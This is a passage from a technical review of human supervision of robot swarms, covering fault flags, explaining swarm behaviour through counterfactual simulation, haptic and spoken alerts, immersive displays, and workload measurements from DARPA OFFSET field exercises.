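Acting on every flag could do more harm than ignoring them all. A supervisor who shut down all the suspects in the example would lose about ten healthy robots to remove four faulty ones. Even a correctly flagged robot may be worth leaving alone, because a slow robot still delivers some boxes. In preliminary simulations by Lee and Hauert, all six automatic responses to half-speed robots, including removing them, made the swarm perform worse, with scores from −0.22 to −0.32 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

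Different faults also need different responses. If a robot's motors have failed but it can still receive commands, switching off its infrared signals should stop it from holding the swarm back, though it would remain an obstacle. The interface could offer that option beside the flag, along with the evidence for the fault and the expected harm if the robot turns out to be healthy.

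## What should a swarm be able to explain?

A state display can flag a robot whose motor has failed without showing whether that failure stopped the swarm. An explanation connects the halt to its causes. The supervisor may ask why the swarm halted, why it did not go round the building instead, or what it would do with ten more robots. Answering each question requires comparing what happened with something that did not happen, so a display of the current state is not enough.

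*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) draws on research into how people explain things to each other. People want to know why an event happened instead of what they expected, and rarely want its complete cause. An explanation that covers only this difference is called contrastive. The paper also describes a tension between simplicity and adequacy, because an explanation has to be short enough to take in but still include everything that matters.

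An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that the factors it names did produce the outcome. People can't judge this from the wording, because a false explanation can be as short and convincing as a true one.

### Why causes are hard to assign

A common test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose a swarm commits to a site when at least 60 robots support it, and 70 do. Removing any one supporter leaves 69, so the swarm still commits. By this test, no single robot caused the decision, although the supporters caused it together.

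The answer also depends on when the robot disappears. If the first scout to find the site had failed before recruiting anyone, the site might never have gained any support, whereas losing the same robot ten minutes later might have made no difference.

Testing every possible group of robots, instead of each individual, soon becomes impossible because a swarm of 100 robots contains about 10³⁰ groups. Explanation is also difficult when the same settings can produce either a ring or a flock. The answer to "why a ring?" may then be that the swarm could have formed either one by chance.

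### What swarm experts would ask

In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn used an online questionnaire to ask 26 swarm experts what a swarm should explain. They recruited through two mailing lists and excluded four people with less than a year's experience and two who did not finish the questionnaire.

The experts read a scenario in which a hurricane had trapped people under debris and a swarm of drones had to find survivors, assess their condition and advise where to send ground vehicles. The scenario included two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to its destination. In the other, it searched the area but missed some casualties. The experts explained each failure and listed the questions they would ask to diagnose it. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each appeared.

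| Category | Explanations | Questions | Example of an explanation | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | The robots disagreed about a casualty's features | What percentage of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | The swarm is avoiding obstacles | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Conditions are limiting the robots' links | How accurately do the robots exchange information? |
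| Hardware | 16 | 5 | The casualty was out of sensor range | What are the sensors' limits? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Another cluster should have found this casualty | Why are this many robots searching this area? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | The swarm lacked training in such surroundings | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

Questions about consensus covered more than the size of the majority. One expert wanted to know which opinions were emerging, whether one dominated and how it would develop. A quorum display partly provides this information by showing the support for each site and how that support is changing. Other questions were about alternatives, such as what would happen if one cluster took over another's task.

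The experts blamed communication or hardware in 35 of their 100 explanations but asked about them in only 11 of their 57 questions. A designer who worked only from the questions could leave out information about what the experts consider common causes of failure.

The experts gave incompatible explanations for why the swarm had stopped. One thought the drones were charging their batteries as planned, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that the faster ones were waiting for the slower ones. All three are consistent with a stationary swarm. The failure was hypothetical, so the explanations could not be checked against a true cause. The counts show which causes experts think of, not how common those causes are or which explanations are right.

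Some of the experts' answers also suit planned teams better than swarms. Naiseh and colleagues excluded systems in which robots carry out explicit plans, but several experts referred to an initial plan or a task assignment. Such an answer explains a drone's position only if an operator sent its cluster there.

The experts said that producing explanations is difficult because it takes computing power and attention, and because the amount of irrelevant detail grows with the number of robots. One warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could delay the operator's reaction. The experts wanted tools that would summarise the robots' explanations.

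The third difficulty was soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation reflects the system's state. Reports may be missing or out of date, so experts suggested measuring soundness before showing an explanation, and one suggested hiding explanations that no longer matched the swarm. Hiding them is a poor solution when messages are slow, because every explanation would be out of date. Showing the time each explanation applies to would be better.

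The survey provides a useful list of topics but is weak evidence of what supervisors need. Twenty of the 26 respondents were researchers, lecturers or PhD students, and 16 had five years' experience or less. One person might also have contributed several answers to a category. Naiseh and colleagues did not test any of the explanations on supervisors and acknowledge that their analysis is incomplete.

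### Planned teams are easier to explain

Route-planning software can answer some "why not?" questions directly. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts who worked on warehouses, mines and computer games, then gave a questionnaire to ten more. They also built simple prototypes for the questionnaire's participants to criticise.

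One prototype explained why a robot took path Y instead of path Z by forcing the robot to take Z, replanning all the routes and comparing the total costs. If the new cost was higher, that was the reason for choosing Y, and if the costs were equal, the choice had been arbitrary. Another searched for the lowest priority at which the planner would give the robot path Z.

The first answer is faithful if the planner always finds the lowest-cost solution, because cost then determines the route. But the experts pointed out that most real systems use faster planners that can miss that solution. The true reason may then be that the planner never considered path Z, or discarded it too early. Participants also criticised the explanations for concentrating on one robot instead of also covering the others that its route affected.

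A swarm has no overall plan to solve again, so it cannot answer that "the cost would be higher". Some of the experts' other ideas do apply to swarms. They observed that congestion often starts with a "core event", such as one robot blocking a path, whose effects spread from robot to robot. A swarm's records could help locate such an event by showing which robots slowed down first.

One of the experts doubted that people working beside robots need explanations as urgently as they need robots to behave as expected. A supervisor who has learned to expect a swarm to form a ring may not need to ask why it did. But even a swarm the supervisor knows well can fail in new ways, and the supervisor then needs to know the cause.

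### Filtering the robots' own reports

The robots themselves are the simplest source of explanations. *Human-agent Explainability*, by Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, presents HAEXA, an architecture in which each drone sends messages such as "Package 4 is damaged. I can't deliver it" and gives each one a priority. An assistant program passes on only the messages whose priority is above a threshold set by the operator.

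They tested it with 27 students, who watched simulated drones delivering packages. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them and eight saw a filtered selection. The simulations included problems such as low batteries and damaged packages, and the last one had ten drones. Students who received explanations, filtered or not, rated their own understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who received none (p = .018). They also agreed more strongly that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (p = .029).

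The benefit of filtering was less certain. The filtered and unfiltered groups had only eight people each, and the difference in their answers on whether watching once was enough fell just short of significance (p = .058). Naiseh and colleagues summarise the HAEXA research as showing that people preferred filtered explanations and that these led to more trust and understanding, but this comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. The two questions also measured how well students thought they understood, not whether they were right.

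A drone can accurately explain why it refused to deliver a damaged package, because its program records both the damage and the refusal. Messages from individual robots are less suitable for explaining group behaviour. Suppose 40 robots jam a doorway and each reports that it is waiting for a neighbour. A filter that removes low-priority messages would discard all 40, although together they explain the jam. The filter should therefore count similar messages before discarding them, and show "40 robots waiting near the doorway".

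### Looking for causes in group indicators

An outside observer can also look for explanations in the robots' movements. *Swarm Analytics* (Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) organises 42 indicators, called information markers, that a computer can calculate from positions alone. Some, such as speed and turning, describe individuals. Others describe the whole group or the influence of one member on another. For example, transfer entropy measures how much one robot's past movement helps to predict another's next movement.

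They tested the indicators in simulations of a sheepdog herding 20 sheep. The seven types of sheep differed in speed and in how strongly they responded to the dog and to one another. A decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, had to identify each sheep's type. With all 42 indicators, it was correct in up to 88.7 percent of cases.

That figure may be too high because the researchers calculated the indicators over overlapping stretches of time and shuffled the results before dividing them into training and test data. Nearly identical stretches could therefore end up in both. With stretches of 20 observations, accuracy was 88.7 percent when neighbouring stretches shared three-quarters of their data, but 79.7 percent when they shared one quarter. Greater overlap also produced more training data, so leakage between the two sets may not explain the whole difference.

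The most important indicator is hard to single out because each can partly substitute for others, just as each of the 70 supporters was dispensable in the colony example. In another test, which used a version with 23 indicators, removing any one of them and retraining lowered accuracy from 83 percent to 78 at worst. Removing ten together lowered it to 54 percent, even though those ten had seemed to add little unique information.

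Indicators can support an explanation, but they do not establish a cause. If a swarm spreads out before it stops, the spreading may have broken its communication links, or a wall may have caused both the spreading and the stop. Even transfer entropy can suggest that one robot influences another when both are reacting to the same wall at different times. The data can show that "spread rose 20 seconds before the stop", but saying "the swarm stopped because it spread out" requires further evidence.

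### Re-running the swarm with one change

Counterfactual simulation can provide some of that evidence. It reconstructs the situation before the event, changes one factor and checks whether the event still happens.

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues let a language model run such experiments in a driving simulator. The model could add or remove a car, or change how one behaved from a chosen moment onward. After up to ten rounds, it wrote an explanation. In one scenario, car 0 moved left just as car 1 merged into its lane. When the simulator prevented the merge, car 0 stayed in its lane, so the model could name the merge as the cause.

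The experiment tested five language models on ten scenarios with up to five cars. A different language model acted as judge, comparing the explanations with an expert's account and scoring them from 1 to 5. Simulation raised every model's average score, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. With the new explanations, the judge predicted a car's goal more accurately for four of the five models, but predicted its next action less accurately for three.

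The gains in correctness scores are probably exaggerated. For the simulation method, the researchers reported the best explanation from all rounds, chosen partly by the same correctness scores, while the models without simulation had only one attempt. No human participants judged the explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues also say it is unclear how the method would scale to many more agents.

Removing each robot in turn from a swarm of 200 and repeating each test 20 times would take 4,000 runs. Removing every pair in the same way would take 398,000. It makes more sense to find a few plausible causes in the records and simulate only those.

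The type of change matters too. Deleting a motorless robot from the simulation removes both an obstacle and a source of signals, so if the swarm then moves on, the test does not show which of the two was holding it back. Switching off the robot's signals but leaving it in place would separate the two effects.

This method can come closer to faithfulness than filtering or indicators because it tests the proposed cause, though only in a simulated swarm. If re-running the simulation unchanged doesn't usually reproduce the event, the simulation is missing something and its answers are unreliable. The written explanation can also misrepresent the results. Gyevnár and colleagues found that one language model sometimes based its explanation only on its latest experiment, and its scores dropped.

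### Asking a language model

Language models could make all these methods easier to use by letting supervisors ask questions in their own words. So far, most language-model interfaces for swarms transmit commands instead. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes a system that turns keywords such as "move" and "patrol" into four possible commands. The user picks one and sends it to one of three small wheeled robots by text, voice or direct control. The robots report what they have done, but the system does not answer questions about why they did it.

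The evaluation provides little evidence about users, because a formula in the software calculates the "satisfaction" level and the paper leaves large user studies for later. One result also shows how a clear status message can be wrong. The results list the system's interpretation of the command "run right" as "Patrol mode activated". A supervisor who saw only that message would have misunderstood what the robots had been told to do.

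More recent systems also concentrate on control. *CommandSwarm* (2026) converts speech or text into behaviour trees, which are structured instructions for robots. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write software that lets people control 50 simulated robots with gestures they choose. The user study in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* also tested controls, not explanations.

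*LLM2Swarm* (2024) comes closer to explanation. When the user gives an "Inform" prompt, the selected robot produces a readable summary of the interactions. The summary was correct in the demonstration, but there was no user study. A summary of messages describes what the robots communicated, which may not be what caused their collective behaviour.

A language model given only positions and messages can produce a plausible story about any stopped swarm, much as the experts did in the survey. Its answer should therefore link each claim to a record or simulation that the supervisor can open.

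*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a test that researchers could adapt for swarms. A judge reads a language model's explanation of an answer, then predicts how the model will respond to a changed question. Supervisors could similarly read an explanation of why a swarm stopped, then predict whether it would still stop with a wider doorway or ten fewer robots. If they predicted better than people who had read no explanation, that would show the explanation was useful. It might still be unfaithful, because a supervisor can predict correctly from a factor that merely accompanies the cause.

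### Three explanations for one stopped swarm

Suppose 60 robots travelling to a goal stop 40 metres short of it. As in the survey, several explanations are plausible. An object may be blocking the way, robot 17 may have lost its motors and be holding the others back, or many robots may never have received the goal.

The computer first checks the robots' records. It then simulates the minute before the stop 20 times without changes. The swarm stops in 18 of these runs, so the simulation reproduces the event well. Finally, the computer corrects one suspected problem at a time and runs another 20 simulations for each.

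| Possible cause | What the records show | Change in the simulation | Runs in which the swarm still stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object blocks the way | Three robots at the front detect an object | Remove the object | 17 of 20 |
| Robot 17 holds the others back | It stopped 40 seconds before the rest, which keep turning back to it | Restore its motors | 4 of 20 |
| Many robots lack the goal | 58 of 60 have it | Give it to the other two | 18 of 20 |

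The records are evidence against the third explanation, because only two robots lack the goal. They are consistent with both of the other explanations, since the object is there and robot 17 did stop first. Simulations can help distinguish between these two. Removing the object makes no more difference than chance would, while restoring robot 17's motors usually lets the swarm continue.

If the swarm had still stopped in about 18 runs after each change, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the object and robot 17 might each have been enough to stop it alone. The computer should check for this by correcting both at once before it rules either out.

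In this case, the display could show: "Stopped because robot 17 cannot move and the others keep returning to it. When robot 17's motors worked, the swarm continued in 16 of 20 simulations." A supervisor who asked why the swarm didn't go round the object could learn that the object probably didn't stop it. The message should also give the time of the latest reports.

The supervisor can then test the explanation on the real swarm by switching off robot 17's signals. If the other robots leave, the explanation gains support and the mission can continue. If they stay, the simulation is probably missing something, and the supervisor should send a robot to inspect the object.

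## Do touch, sound and immersive displays help?

All the displays described so far are visual, so a supervisor can't read why a swarm stopped while also watching a map. Touch and sound could convey some of this information instead. Neither carries much detail, but a few group quantities, such as spread and connectedness, usually change slowly enough for a vibration or a short spoken message to keep the supervisor up to date. Immersive displays, which surround the viewer with a three-dimensional scene, are still visual, but they can show the height and depth that a flat map of a flying swarm leaves out.

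Haptic displays work through touch. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) divides them into wearable devices, such as gloves, vests and suits, and grounded ones, such as a motorised handle on a desk. Wearable devices give signals on the skin. Grounded devices can push back against the hand, so they can also convey position, velocity, force and torque.

### Turning a group quantity into a signal

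Suppose a designer wants a handle to feel stiffer as the swarm spreads out. The handle acts like a spring, so the force on the hand is the stiffness multiplied by the distance the hand has moved. If the swarm's spread, s, ranges from 10 to 50 metres, the stiffness in newtons per metre could be

k = 50 + 5(s − 10)

The handle resists a 2-centimetre movement with a force of 1 newton when the swarm is compact and 5 newtons when it is fully spread out.

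This mapping has a weakness if people notice relative changes in stiffness. Suppose a person needs a change of 20 percent. From a spread of 10 metres, 2 more metres are enough, but from 40 metres it takes another 8. The signal is therefore least sensitive when the swarm is closest to breaking up. Multiplying the stiffness by the same factor for every extra metre avoids this:

k = 50 × 5^((s − 10)/40)

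Each noticeable step in the spread is now about 4.5 metres, and the whole range has about nine distinguishable levels. A number on a screen could show the spread to the nearest metre.

The supervisor also has to move the handle to feel its stiffness, so someone waiting for a swarm to settle feels nothing. If the same handle steers the swarm, the added stiffness makes steering harder.

Loss of connection is an event, so an on-off signal suits it better. A belt could vibrate when algebraic connectivity falls below 0.05. If the value hovered around 0.05, the belt would keep starting and stopping, so it should stop only when the value rises to, say, 0.08. The vibration would warn the supervisor that the swarm might split, but it would not show where.

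In *Team-level properties for haptic human-swarm interactions*, Setter, Kawashima and Egerstedt (2015) argue that only some properties of a group suit haptic feedback, and they define the characteristics such a property needs. They propose one called manipulability, which describes how effectively a leader robot moves the rest of the group. A person steers the leader while the other robots try to maintain their distances from one another.

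Suppose a leader and one follower are 10 metres apart. If the leader moves 1 metre directly away, the follower has to move 1 metre to restore the distance. If the leader moves 1 metre sideways, the distance grows by only 5 centimetres, so the follower barely moves. A handle that pushes back harder in the sideways direction lets the person feel which commands will have little effect. Setter and colleagues tried feedback based on manipulability, which describes the effect of the person's own input, with a haptic joystick and a team of mobile robots and found it workable. Such feedback helps more with steering than with monitoring a swarm that is running by itself.

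### Spoken and vibrating alerts

The clearest evidence for alerts comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Extreme Scalability* (Haas, Fields and colleagues, 2009) simulated 40 small aircraft that accompanied a convoy of four trucks and searched for roadside bombs. Sixteen Marines monitored a screen with a live overhead view, text messages about the swarm and the convoy, and green, yellow or red lights for four measures of the swarm's health (speed, strength, capability and dispersion).

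In some conditions, each change also triggered a spoken message in the Marine's headphones (such as "Dispersion Yellow"), a vibration from a belt, or both. The direction of the sound or vibration indicated the type of message: front left for the swarm's health, straight ahead for its communications and front right for the convoy. The Marines pressed one of three buttons to identify the type, then named the exact signal aloud. Meanwhile, they did a second task on another screen, clicking, dragging and selecting text.

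| Signals | Response time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 2.84 s | 27.4 |
| Screen and speech | 1.55 s | 9.6 |
| Screen and vibration | 1.71 s | 10.9 |
| Screen, speech and vibration | 1.38 s | 11.4 |

The Marines identified 99.9 percent of the signals correctly. Adding speech, vibration or both significantly reduced response time and workload compared with the screen alone, but the three combinations did not differ significantly from one another. Most (73 percent) preferred all three kinds of signal together.

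The vibration carried much less information than the speech. A buzz at the front left meant that one of the four health lights had changed, and the Marine still had to look at the screen to find out which one and to what colour. Yet the vibration saved almost as much time as the speech, so much of the benefit may have come from telling people when to look. A brief cue can speed up a visual search even if it doesn't indicate what to look for. Haas and colleagues did not test a plain beep, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the alert itself and how much from its content.

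This was also a recognition test, since the Marines could not control the swarm during the task. It measured how fast they noticed and named a change, not whether they supervised better. Haas and colleagues argue that 1.5 seconds can matter in military operations. The same difference would matter much less in the colony experiments, where participants gave the "decide" command more than half a minute after a colony had committed.

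Speech becomes less useful as alerts become more frequent. If the fault detector in the earlier example ran checks every ten seconds, it would raise about one false alarm a second, leaving hardly any time to speak each one. Group-level alerts are rarer, so they suit speech better.

The second year of the project examined how people give commands to a swarm rather than how well they understand it. Haas, Fields and colleagues (2010), in the *Extreme Scalability* report on that year, had 12 Marines place targets, waypoints and areas of interest on a map using speech and touch. Most (58 percent) almost always spoke before touching the screen.

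### Feeling the swarm through a handle

Force feedback has a mixed record in steering tasks. In *Using Coverage for Measuring the Effect of Haptic Feedback*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2013) had participants search for targets with a simulated swarm. Participants covered significantly more area with haptic and visual feedback than with visual feedback alone in all but one environment, where the difference was not significant. A companion paper, *Using Haptic Feedback in Human Robotic Swarms Interaction* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2013), also found a benefit in only some environments. Both papers conclude that haptic feedback did not reduce performance in any environment, although a non-significant difference is weak evidence that it did no harm.

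The feedback in this line of research was at least partly about the robots' surroundings. *Using haptic feedback in human swarm interaction* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies in which feeling the forces from nearby obstacles could improve performance, and participants did best when they could both see and feel those forces. Such feedback could help a supervisor without indicating whether the robots agree or are about to split.

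*SwarmTouch* (2019) describes a wearable device designed to convey the state of the swarm rather than the distance to obstacles or the direction to fly. The wearer leads a group of tiny quadcopters, and simulated springs and dampers link the aircraft to one another.

McDonald, Colton and colleagues (2017), in *Haptic Shape-Based Management of Robot Teams in Cordon and Patrol*, let people feel the shape of a team as if it were modelling clay. Ten simulated robots travelled between buildings and surrounded them automatically. Software placed a chain of overlapping virtual spheres through the robots' positions, and a desktop device moved a cursor around the scene. When the cursor pressed into the spheres, the device pushed back with a force

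f = −Σ kᵢeᵢ

where eᵢ is how far, and in which direction, the cursor has pressed into sphere i, and kᵢ is that sphere's stiffness. The operator could trace the team's outline without changing it, or press harder to reshape it in another mode.

Nineteen participants searched for hidden points around the buildings in four six-minute sessions, with and without force feedback and at two levels of difficulty. The points came in groups of up to three, and the robots had to detect a whole group within a short time, so the team's shape mattered. Sensor readings appeared on a second screen, so participants had to look away from the robots to read them.

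Force feedback significantly increased the share of points found in the hard sessions. The gain of about 5 percentage points in the easy sessions was not significant, nor was the rise in workload of about 5 points in the hard sessions.

McDonald and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants being able to look at the sensor readings while feeling the team's shape. But situation-awareness scores did not improve significantly, and participants responded no better to messages that arrived during the task. As McDonald and colleagues also suggest, participants may have used the forces mainly to find the team with the cursor before reshaping it, which would mean that touch improved their steering more than their understanding.

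A follow-up with seven people hid the robots' positions but kept the force feedback. In the easy world, participants scored within 2 percent of their results with visible robots, and in the hard world, within 6 percent. This is encouraging for dark or smoky places where cameras fail. But no condition removed both sight and touch, and the robots surrounded buildings by themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of the performance depended on touch.

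In *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* (Morcos and Crane, 2026), participants controlled a drone formation while wearing a vest and sleeves that vibrated to indicate when the formation was deforming and how close a gate was. The vibrations helped participants keep the formation together and made them more aware of where the following drones were, without increasing perceived mental workload. The vibrations helped only modestly in locating gates, and whether participants avoided obstacles still depended mainly on how well they could see.

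This differs from the result with the clay-like team, where touch did not improve situation awareness. One possible reason is that participants in that study could already see the robots' positions on a screen, whereas a pilot with a poor view may have no other way to know what the following drones are doing. If so, touch would be most useful for group quantities that are hard to see.

### Inside the swarm

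An overhead view shows a swarm's extent and connections, but it needs either an extra camera platform, which can fail, or software that reconstructs the scene. A first-person view from a camera on one of the robots needs neither, but walls and other robots can hide part of the swarm.

*First-Person View Interfaces for Teleoperation of Aerial Swarms* (Jarvis, Toumieh and Floreano, 2025) compared different views as people piloted a simulated swarm through an obstacle course. Participants preferred views from the back of the swarm and performed better with them. Views from the front made them fly faster and crash more often. Showing several views at once slowed participants down, and they concentrated on the largest one even when it was not the most useful. The study evaluated the displays by how people flew and did not ask them questions about the swarm's state.

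In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, Chen, Giannoli and Floreano (2026) kept the rear view and changed the controls. Fourteen people wearing virtual reality headsets flew 15 simulated drones through seven gates at different heights. With body control, leaning moved the swarm horizontally, raising both hands moved it up, spreading the hands widened the formation and turning the head rotated the view. The alternative was an ordinary drone transmitter with two sticks and a knob.

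Participants finished 19.4 percent (22 seconds) faster with body control than with the transmitter, and 13 of the 14 were faster. They also changed several commands at once more often, for example by widening the formation without pausing its forward movement. All 14 rated body control as more physically demanding, by an average of 41 points. Crashes, disconnections and overall workload did not differ significantly. The software calibrated body control to each person and smoothed it but did neither for the transmitter, so the improvement may not come from body movement alone.

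The experiment tested both groups of controls with the same headset and view, so it provides no evidence that immersion helps people understand a swarm. Chen and colleagues built their simulation on a framework by Chin and colleagues, whose 2026 paper deals more directly with adding multisensory feedback to first-person swarm control.

The study with a shepherding robot has the same limitation. Twenty-four people in virtual reality had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. They penned about 20 on average when they gave the robot whole tasks, such as circling the flock or driving it forward, and about 10 when they steered it with a joystick. Workload on a 21-point scale was 9.7 with whole tasks and 11.9 with the joystick. Participants wore headsets in both conditions. The field was flat and had no obstacles, so there was little three-dimensional layout to understand.

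Part of the improvement may come from better sensing by the software. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, the robot planned its path around the flock's convex hull, which the computer calculated from the exact position of every animal. Participants using the joystick had to judge the flock's edge by eye. A display that drew the hull for them might have narrowed the gap, but the study did not test one.

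To test whether immersion helps supervisors perceive a swarm's state, a study would need to show them the same swarm, with the same controls, on a headset and on a flat screen, then ask questions such as which group is higher or which robots are about to lose contact. Augmented reality, which draws graphics over a person's view of the real surroundings, could show communication links between nearby robots, but its benefit would depend on whether people noticed a weakening link sooner than they would on a map.

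### Signals from the swarm itself

People near a swarm may have no display. A firefighter who meets a group of robots in a corridor can see only their movements and lights, so the robots would have to show the group's state themselves.

Lights on the robots can show the swarm's collective state without a central computer. Suppose each of the four robots from the averaging example has a lamp whose colour shows the heading that robot currently favours. As the robots average their headings, the four colours merge into one. If the middle link fails, the lamps settle on two colours, so a bystander can see the split.

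Robots can also signal through movement, for instance by drawing together or slowing down in unison when they are about to leave. But moving to communicate uses time and battery charge that could go to the task. The signal also has to differ from the swarm's ordinary behaviour. If circling meant "low battery", a flock that formed a ring by chance would give a false warning.

People can recognise a signal and still not know what to do about it. Someone guessing among four possible meanings will be right 25 percent of the time, so a score of 60 percent would show that the signal is partly readable. To show that it improves supervision, an experiment would have to measure what people do next, such as whether a firefighter clears a corridor in time and leaves the robots alone when nothing is wrong.

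## How do trust and workload hold up in teams and field trials?

Most experiments on swarm displays have used simulated robots and brief training, and many participants were students. A supervisor in the field may work for hours with failing radios and people near the aircraft. The best evidence about field conditions comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA had teams send large groups of robots through mock towns on army training sites.

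### One commander and a mock town

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team's part in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small ground robots and multirotor aircraft searched buildings for coded tags that stood for targets, civilians and hazards. Some tags could disable a vehicle until a simulated medic revived it.

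One person, the swarm commander, gave orders such as "survey this building". A central dispatcher program chose suitable vehicles nearby unless the commander picked them by hand. Each vehicle then planned its own route. Because a program assigned the tasks, the vehicles were closer to a planned team than to a swarm in the strict sense. The exercise therefore tested whether one person can keep track of many robots, but hardly tested whether a person can interpret emergent behaviour.

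The commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a model of the town, using hand controllers to move, turn and enlarge it. The display was layered, showing groups first and individual vehicles on request. Vehicles carrying out the same order had the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle opened an icon showing its type, equipment, battery level, current task and whether its reports were up to date. Other panels counted the available vehicles and listed current orders and known hazards. Sounds marked important events, and a synthetic voice announced failed orders. Adams and colleagues did not compare this display with another, so the exercise can't show how much it helped.

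### How hard did the commanders work?

Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so the results apply to only two expert users.

Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speaking and listening effort. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual effort into one score, where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

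Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were at overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates alone. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The table shows five of the 12 shifts.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimated workload | Commander's own rating | Estimates at overload |
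|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 51.9 | 22.1 | 9.5% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 44.4 | 35.2 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 real, 30 simulated | 50.5 | 43.9 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday, high wind | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 50.3 | 32.7 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 42.2 | 37.5 | 0% |

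The highest share of overload occurred on a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, in a hotel conference room where the team had taken shelter from the rain. Yet the commander's own workload ratings were lowest on that shift. Across all 12 shifts, the average estimates and average ratings were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), so at least one of them must be a poor measure of workload.

The estimates have several weaknesses. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual effort with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Visual effort is probably the most important part of the job when a hundred vehicles are spread over a town, and a fixed average cannot show when it rises. The noise meter also failed during every shift, so the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values in a plausible range. Stress seems to have inflated the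 estimates of physical effort. At the start of visitors' day, the estimate was 61, while the commander's own rating was 18.

No workload estimate fell to the level of underload, but this is weak evidence that the commanders never became bored or inattentive, because filling gaps with averages keeps the estimates away from both ends of the scale.

Adams and colleagues state that the commanders completed their missions, but the study's objective measures all concern workload. It has no score for mission success, no count of missed faults and no test of what the commanders knew about the swarm.

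### What pushed workload up?

On visitors' day, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible during the first 35 minutes, while guests watched. In that period, 16 percent of the workload estimates were at overload, compared with 5 percent afterwards.

The highest workload estimate of the exercise, 70, came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles above the launch area were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been hit by a hazard. The longest spell of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and had a similar cause, as the commander was working out how many vehicles were active, disabled or in need of new batteries. The display counted available vehicles by type, but a count by condition (active, blocked, disabled or returning) might have let the commander answer these questions about collective state at a glance.

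The longest spell came on the windy day, while the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to send orders through a malfunctioning system. Here too, the number of vehicles was a poor indicator of how hard the job was. One commander later said "We were flying blind" about a period when the team kept sending orders even though position reports were at least half a minute out of date.

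Workload may also depend on how many vehicles the supervisor was watching a moment ago. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. When a swarm grew or shrank slightly, people continued to report the workload of its previous size, which was higher for larger swarms. This effect was weaker after large changes. Small changes hardly affected performance. In the field, hazards and empty batteries constantly change the size of a fleet, so a commander may still feel the strain of a busy period after some of the vehicles have gone.

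### Counting the robots and the people

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but their vehicle counts need careful interpretation. On visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, during a two-hour shift, but they may not all have been moving at once. On the windy day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, but all of them were simulated. The largest fleet had 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated. Two commanders shared it and deployed 110.

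A news article, Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, claims that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team designed the system for 250 vehicles and had 183 real ones at the final exercise. Simulated vehicles could have made up the difference, but the workload study lists no shift with 250.

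"One person" also needs qualifying, because other people set up the dispatcher, changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and walked among the landed aircraft to revive them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose developers divided the work into five roles. A swarm commander kept an overview without giving orders directly, a swarm operator turned the plan into orders, and a swarm health engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. The other two roles covered field operations and support. With one person in each role, a fleet of 100 would have one person for every 20 robots.

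In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that both commanders answered no when she asked whether they had ever felt unable to continue. In the paper, however, one of them reported feeling "red lined" when having to keep choosing vehicles by hand. Adams called the results a first step. She explained that delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred or more drones, but US rules at the time did not let one person monitor several without specific approval. OFFSET had tested a similar ratio only in military airspace.

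### Two supervisors, one group of robots

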